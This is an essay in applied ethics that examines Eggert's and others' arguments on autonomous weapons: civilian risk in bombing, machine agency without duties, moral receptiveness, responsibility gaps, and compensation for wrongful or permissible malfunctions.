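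Eggert uses the example of Kosovo, where NATO pilots in 1999 flew too high for Serbian anti-aircraft weapons to reach them, which made their bombing less accurate. No NATO forces died in the campaign, but it killed an estimated 500 civilians. McMahan argued that NATO could shift some of the harm to Kosovar Albanian civilians because they, unlike its own forces, would benefit.

Eggert objects that these civilians had done nothing to become liable. She also argues that we cannot presume their consent, since they would do better still if someone else bore the risk. The bombing may have benefited the group, but not the people it killed. McMahan denies that belonging to a group can make a person liable to attack, and Eggert thinks it should not weaken anyone's protection against being harmed as a side effect either.

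The principle does work for harms that the benefit outweighs. If a man is hanging from a cliff and Rescuer can either break his arm while pulling him up or break a bystander's arm, Rescuer should break the man's arm. The man would still be much better off overall, and the bystander would gain nothing. But suppose one way of rescuing the man carries a 50 per cent risk of dropping him, while the other carries a 50 per cent risk of dislodging a rock that will kill the bystander. Eggert says that if an attacker pushed the man off, his prospect of benefiting doesn't settle who should bear the risk, and Rescuer could flip a coin. The supposed benefit is only that he escapes a wrong he had a right not to suffer. If he merely tripped, she thinks Rescuer may put the risk on him.

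This is hard to accept from the bystander's position, since her chance of being killed depends on how a stranger came to be hanging there. A simpler reason to spare her is that the rock would kill someone who was safe, whereas if Rescuer loses his grip, he fails to save someone who was already going to die. Bombing is different. If a bomb hits the people it was meant to rescue, it kills them just as actively as it kills anyone else, so Eggert's argument is more convincing about Kosovo than about the cliff.

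Defenders of the principle can reply that before the bombing starts, nobody knows who will die, and each civilian's chances of survival improve. Eggert answers that this may show how to share risk fairly among the civilians, but not why they should bear it instead of the soldiers. That seems right, though it leaves open how much risk soldiers must take, since Eggert claims only that the fact that the civilians stand to benefit does not decide the question.

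The same reasoning plausibly applies to precise weapons. Suppose an army liberating a town expects artillery to kill ten residents, drones alone to kill four, and drones working with soldiers on the ground to kill one. The residents are better off with drones alone than with artillery, and necessity gives the army a reason to prefer the drones. But that improvement does not show that the army may choose four deaths over one to keep its soldiers out of danger. The army would need another justification for that choice, such as the size of the risk to the soldiers.

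### What the weapon was aiming at

Judging whether the harm to those residents is justified also requires knowing what the attack was for. Eggert makes this point about machines in her 2023 work on autonomised harming, using two familiar cases. In Tactical Bombing, a pilot bombs an unjust enemy's weapons factory and foresees that some civilians nearby will die. In Terror Bombing, a pilot kills civilians deliberately to demoralise the enemy. Most people think the two cases differ morally, even if the same number die.

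Suppose an autonomous weapon kills several civilians and destroys a nearby weapons factory. If the attack on the factory served a just aim and the deaths were an unavoidable side effect, they might have a lesser-evil justification, and we can ask whether they were proportionate. If the weapon malfunctioned, or someone hacked it to kill civilians, and it destroyed the factory by accident, the killing was wrong. The results could look the same in each case, and if the system is opaque, it may be impossible to tell which happened.

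Philosophers disagree about whether intentions affect permissibility, and it is unclear whether a machine has any. Eggert suggests that a machine may at least have objectives. One could look at the officer who launched the system, whose orders might show that the factory was the target. But they wouldn't show whether the system was still pursuing that target when it fired. Necessity raises the same problem, even for people who think intentions are irrelevant, because we can't say whether there was a less harmful way to achieve an end until we know what the end was.

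## What changes when no moral agent decides

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a civilian by mistake, and investigators find nothing that could have justified her death. It seems obvious that she was wronged, not just unlucky. But on the usual view, violating someone's right means breaching a duty to that person, and a machine has no duties. Eggert calls this problem Agency Without Duties. An autonomous system can act with considerable independence from people without having the duties that normally come with it.

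The people who built or launched the weapon will often have breached their duties to the victim. Eggert is interested in the remaining cases, in which the system acts so independently that nobody can trace the death to a human breach of duty. She assumes for the sake of argument that the system's agency is its own, and grants that the questions become more familiar if that agency reduces to human agency.

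### Who wrongs the victim?

Eggert rejects the view that the civilian was simply unlucky, like someone struck by lightning or attacked by a shark, because on that view the civilian's right makes no difference. Killing someone who has a right to live should have serious consequences, such as a duty to compensate, and nobody owes compensation for lightning. Her objection partly assumes what it needs to show, since it is in doubt whether anything transgressed the civilian's right. Still, lightning is a poor comparison for a weapon that someone chose to deploy.

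Judith Thomson argued that something can violate a right without being a moral agent. Her view would explain why the civilian is wronged and support a claim to compensation. McMahan objects that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot violate a right, because it cannot be subject to moral constraints. Eggert finds Thomson's view oddly appealing for machines, but doubts that it is compatible with the assumption that only responsible agents are subject to moral constraints. We would probably need a new category of agent, one that can violate duties but cannot fulfil them in any meaningful sense.

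Engineers might instead build machines that act as though they had duties. Eggert calls this the Moral Room Approach, after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Mahi Hardalupas adapted it to a room that produces moral decisions. A weapon of this kind would behave as though it knew that civilians have rights. Eggert replies that complying with a duty involves knowing that one has it and deliberately rejecting the alternatives. A simpler objection is that such a machine still has no duties to breach when it kills the wrong person, so the original puzzle remains.

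The case of the blameless driver suggests a fourth answer, though this is an inference from Eggert's work and not her own claim. An officer who launches a well-tested weapon may act reasonably, as Driver does. If the weapon kills a civilian, he has still breached a duty he owed her, judged by all the facts, even though nobody should blame him. This answer fails only if the machine's operation breaks the link between the officer and the death, as another person's free choice might. That seems unlikely, given how little the machine understands. Eggert suggests something similar in a footnote, where she says that under human control, harms by autonomous weapons may count as wrongful failures by people to intervene.

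### Moral receptiveness

Even if a person wrongs the victim, something may be missing from the decision to kill her. Eggert thinks that some decisions should be difficult, and that a moral agent responds to what makes them difficult. She calls this capacity moral receptiveness and divides it into three parts:

- perceiving moral features as moral features;
- reasoning about how they interact, including in situations the agent has not met before;
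- wanting to get the decision right, and having scruples about getting it wrong.

Suppose a commander could stop an invading column by destroying a bridge that refugees are also crossing. She has to notice that the refugees have rights, weigh their lives against those the column threatens, and care which answer is correct. If she destroys the bridge, Eggert thinks she should be troubled by it even if she was justified, because the refugees' deaths are still a real loss.

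In 2023 Eggert wrote that existing AI systems could not assess whether causing a harm was right or wrong. The paper deals with narrow AI, or systems built for specific tasks such as identifying targets. The premise is out of date if applied to AI in general. Given a description of the bridge, a language model in 2026 can point out that the refugees are not liable, set out the considerations on each side and defend a recommendation. It can also explain why people distinguish between killing as a means and killing as a side effect, something Eggert doubted machine learning could work out.

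These abilities are evidence of perception and reasoning, at least as far as behaviour can show them. They are weaker evidence of understanding, because the models were trained on a great deal of human moral argument, and the second part of Eggert's account includes reasoning through cases one has not learned. They show very little about the third part, because a model can write that a decision troubles it whether or not it cares about anything. Eggert sets aside whether AI could ever become morally receptive, and how people could judge the moral views of a machine better at morality than they are.

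A weapon may have none of these abilities. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow discusses a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians. He says the drone could recognise propane tanks and crash into them. Eggert's premise still holds for a system like that.

### Whom to trust with a moral judgement

Eggert concludes from the third part that we have a duty to one another to entrust moral judgements, as far as we can, only to agents capable of wanting to do the right thing. She compares this to the duty to create just institutions, and thinks it explains why we would not appoint psychopaths as judges and why parents must raise their children to be responsible. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and BJ Strawser had already argued that robots cannot make moral decisions for the right reasons. Eggert adds that handing such decisions to them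 may be a distinct wrong against other people.

Many people also lack the capacity for moral receptiveness, or fail to use it. Eggert replies that this only shows that we should not trust every human being with such decisions either. The reply is sound, but it is awkward for armies, which do not usually test recruits for this capacity before arming them. Eggert leaves open how anyone would assess it.

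The example of the judge is also less clear than it looks, because one reason not to appoint a psychopath is that he might judge badly. Many people would still object if his sentences were reliably fairer than his colleagues', and Eggert thinks a defendant's interest in being sentenced by a morally receptive person might be decisive. It is less obvious that a civilian near a battlefield has an equally strong interest of this kind. She might well prefer a machine half as likely to kill her by mistake. Eggert allows for this, since she presents the lack of receptiveness as a reason against delegation that other reasons could outweigh, and she doesn't think it matters at all when a machine sorts recycling.

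How much Eggert's duty forbids also depends on how much judgement people hand over to machines. In an interview with Jacobin, Sparrow finds it hard to be very worried about a modern anti-tank mine that can distinguish a tractor from an armoured vehicle. He also doubts that the Russian drone was fully autonomous, because people had chosen to attack gas cylinders, picked the service station and launched the drone towards it. The moral judgement was therefore largely theirs, even though they made it badly. Eggert's duty applies most clearly to a system that chooses among people. Sparrow expects machines to take over more and more decisions about targets unless people act together to stop it.

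### The robot on the footbridge

Most people think it is permissible to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but wrong to push a man off a footbridge so that his body stops it. A common explanation is that pushing him uses him as a means. Eggert suggests that using him this way is wrong partly because of something about the agent. Similarly, hitting someone on the head is worse than failing to catch a branch that falls on them, even if the injury is the same, partly because of what it shows about the person who does it.

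If a robot pushes the man, this part of the wrong may be absent. This raises what Eggert calls the Problem of Perverting Permissibility, the worry that an act forbidden to a person might become permissible because a machine performs it. If the robot may push him, it is hard to explain why nobody may put the robot on the bridge. But if a person may not push him, it is equally hard to see how getting a robot to do it could be acceptable.

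Eggert suggests relying on the rights of potential victims, which do not depend on who is acting. An engineer might, for example, give a weapon the rule "never kill civilians". This helps because the man on the bridge has the same right to live whoever pushes him. But the person on the side track also has a right to live. To explain why that person may be killed and the man on the bridge may not, we would need a more specific right, such as a right not to be used. The rule about civilians is also much cruder than Eggert's own theory. It forbids killings that might have a lesser-evil justification, and it does not protect soldiers who are not liable to be killed.

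Many cases have a simpler answer, though Eggert does not give it. Somebody who puts a robot on the bridge to push the man is using him as a means, just as if he had installed a trapdoor, so the objection about agents applies to whoever installs the robot. This answer does not help if the robot pushes the man unexpectedly. In that case, the argument has to rely mainly on the man's rights.

### Punishment and responsibility

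Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons leave nobody to hold responsible. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) sets out his argument using the case of an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. According to Sparrow, the designers are not responsible, because they built the system to learn and to behave in ways they could not predict. The commander is not responsible either, because the machine is roughly like a subordinate who disobeyed her. Nobody can punish the machine unless it can suffer, and a machine complex enough to suffer would probably have moral value itself, so sending it to war would still put something of moral value at risk. Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use such weapons.

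Simpson and Müller deny that this kind of responsibility gap exists in war, though they accept that it can exist elsewhere. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, perhaps no one was fully responsible. By contrast, Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, is responsible for what his child soldiers did, because he armed them and led them into attacks where unjust killings were likely. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who isn't competent to do it, and Simpson and Müller think the same is true of giving it to a robot that isn't competent.

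Eggert worries that views of this sort underestimate how far an autonomous system's actions are its own, since its behaviour may be neither predictable nor controllable. But unpredictability seems a reason to blame the person who releases the system rather than excuse him. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a market is responsible for its attacks even though he doesn't know whom it will attack.

The known cases in Ukraine also resemble Kony's more than the parents'. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes an attack near Bakhmut in which ten drones killed at least two soldiers after AI had identified the targets. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area. People who know this before launch cannot plausibly attribute the choice to kill to the machine. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues for rules that reach beyond individual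 human intent. Such rules may be necessary for other systems, but here the intent is easy to find.

### Compensation without a wrongdoer

Even if Sparrow is right that some cases leave a gap in responsibility, Eggert thinks the consequences depend on what we want responsibility for. Punishment requires culpability, which requires moral responsibility, so the gap rules out punishment. It doesn't rule out compensation, because a duty to pay can come from having caused a harm, belonging to a community or having benefited from an injustice. Victims still have claims to compensation when the perpetrator is dead, and they could also have them when the perpetrator was never a moral agent.

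*Compensating Beneficiaries* also supports this, by separating compensation from wrongdoing. The paper concerns military rescues, so applying it to machines is an inference. Suppose foreign troops stop a massacre and, as an unavoidable side effect, a resident loses her leg to one of their shells. The troops were justified, and without them she would be dead. Eggert argues that she may still have a claim to compensation, because we should sometimes measure her loss against what would have happened if other people had acted as they ought to, rather than what would have happened without the shell. In this case, that presumably means a comparison with nobody attempting the massacre.

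Since the troops need not be the ones who pay, it would be natural to look to the attackers, but they may be dead, defeated or unwilling. Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Compensation & Proportionality in War*, argues that those who authorise or commit such infringements and also benefit from them must pay if the unjust aggressor cannot or will not. His argument concerns wars in which people protect their own rights, so it doesn't clearly conflict with Eggert's about rescuers. It fairly clearly implies that a state defending itself with autonomous weapons must pay if the aggressor does not, because the state authorised the weapons and benefits from them, whether or not anyone was to blame for the malfunction.

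Eggert also considers letting people accept responsibility in advance, as if signing a waiver, because they expect to benefit. She sees a difficulty, because we usually hold beneficiaries responsible when they have benefited unjustly, or when nothing else distinguishes the people who might be held responsible. The expected benefit of an autonomous system may be a reduction in harm, which is also what justifies using it.

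None of this makes payment likely. In Mosul and Raqqa, where the United States had few or no ground troops, most of the civilians its airstrikes harmed received no condolence payments. If machines replace soldiers on the ground, even fewer people may be present to find out who was hurt.

Victims may also want more than money. In September 2026 the political theorist Elke Schwarz wrote in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs) that scholars had still not resolved the responsibility gap in a way that took moral responsibility seriously. She traces the word "responsibility" to the idea of answering to someone, and treats it as a relation between people in which those who suffer violence count as human beings rather than data points. A fund can pay a bereaved family without anyone answering to them. An official could explain why the army used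 the weapon, and perhaps apologise, but if the system is opaque, he may be unable to tell the family why it selected their daughter.

### Fewer deaths or more accountability

Eggert thinks that, other things being equal, a world in which the people responsible for a wrong can make amends is better than one in which they cannot. She takes this to be a reason against delegating harm to machines. She holds that the possibility of compensation does not make the harm any more permissible, which answers the worry that her argument would excuse killing people now as long as someone arranged to compensate the victims later.

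The more serious problem is that insisting on accountability may lead to more deaths. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill ten civilians in an operation and a court could punish them, while machines would wrongly kill four and nobody could be punished. Eggert calls it "fetishistic" to prefer the greater harm for the sake of rectification. Doing so would treat people as means to restoring a moral balance. It would also be incoherent, since rectification matters only because of the rights that the extra killings would violate. She doesn't settle how much weight rectification should have, which may vary by case, but she holds that preventing such harms must come first.

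This seems right if the numbers are fixed. They may not be, because the prospect of punishment can make commanders more careful. If nobody is held accountable for the four deaths, the next operation may kill eight. Someone who insists on accountability for this reason is trying to reduce harm, so the charge of fetishism doesn't apply to her. The comparison should therefore include the long-term effects of impunity as well as the machines' error rate.

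### When a malfunction is permissible

Simpson and Müller go further and argue that some deaths that look wrongful would be nobody's fault. In their example, a bridge designed to survive certain loads and weather collapses after rain expected once in 300 years. No one is to blame, because making the bridge stronger would have wasted resources that could do more good elsewhere. They call the reliability that a system ought to have its tolerance level. A drug company may likewise be justified in selling a malaria drug that makes one patient in a thousand hallucinate, although it may owe that patient compensation.

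Simpson and Müller apply the same reasoning to weapons. If a robot attacked one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and that rate was morally permissible, the non-combatant's death would infringe her right without violating it. They require that the robot expose the other side's non-combatants to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

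Simpson and Müller think robots could reduce the risk to everyone, even if the attacking army removes the risk to its own soldiers and leaves civilians with some, which might seem unfair. They illustrate this with a population of 20 million people, each facing a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so that 40 will probably die. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11 but raises the risk to a million people to 1 in 100,000, which is objectionable because it makes some people less safe for the sake of others. Another policy eliminates the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, leaving 10 expected deaths. This policy is unequal, but nobody has reason to prefer the original risk.

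It matters who military robots kill by mistake. Eggert points out that self-driving cars might save people whom drunk drivers would have hit, while killing others who would otherwise have been unharmed. An autonomous weapon could have a similar effect. If it often mistook farm tools for rifles, it might make most civilians safer but put farmers at greater risk. An average error rate would not reveal this, so regulators would have to check the risk to particular groups.

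The choice of baseline is another problem. Simpson and Müller compare the robots with an all-human army, and liken them to a dam that protects villagers from floods but might itself collapse. The comparison works if the war, like the flood, will happen anyway, but it works much less well if the army using the robots is the invader. Eggert argues, in discussing compensation for harms that have already happened, that we should sometimes ask what people ought to have done. Her point seems to apply here too. The invader should not have invaded, and compared with that, its robots make the civilians less safe, however rarely the robots malfunction.
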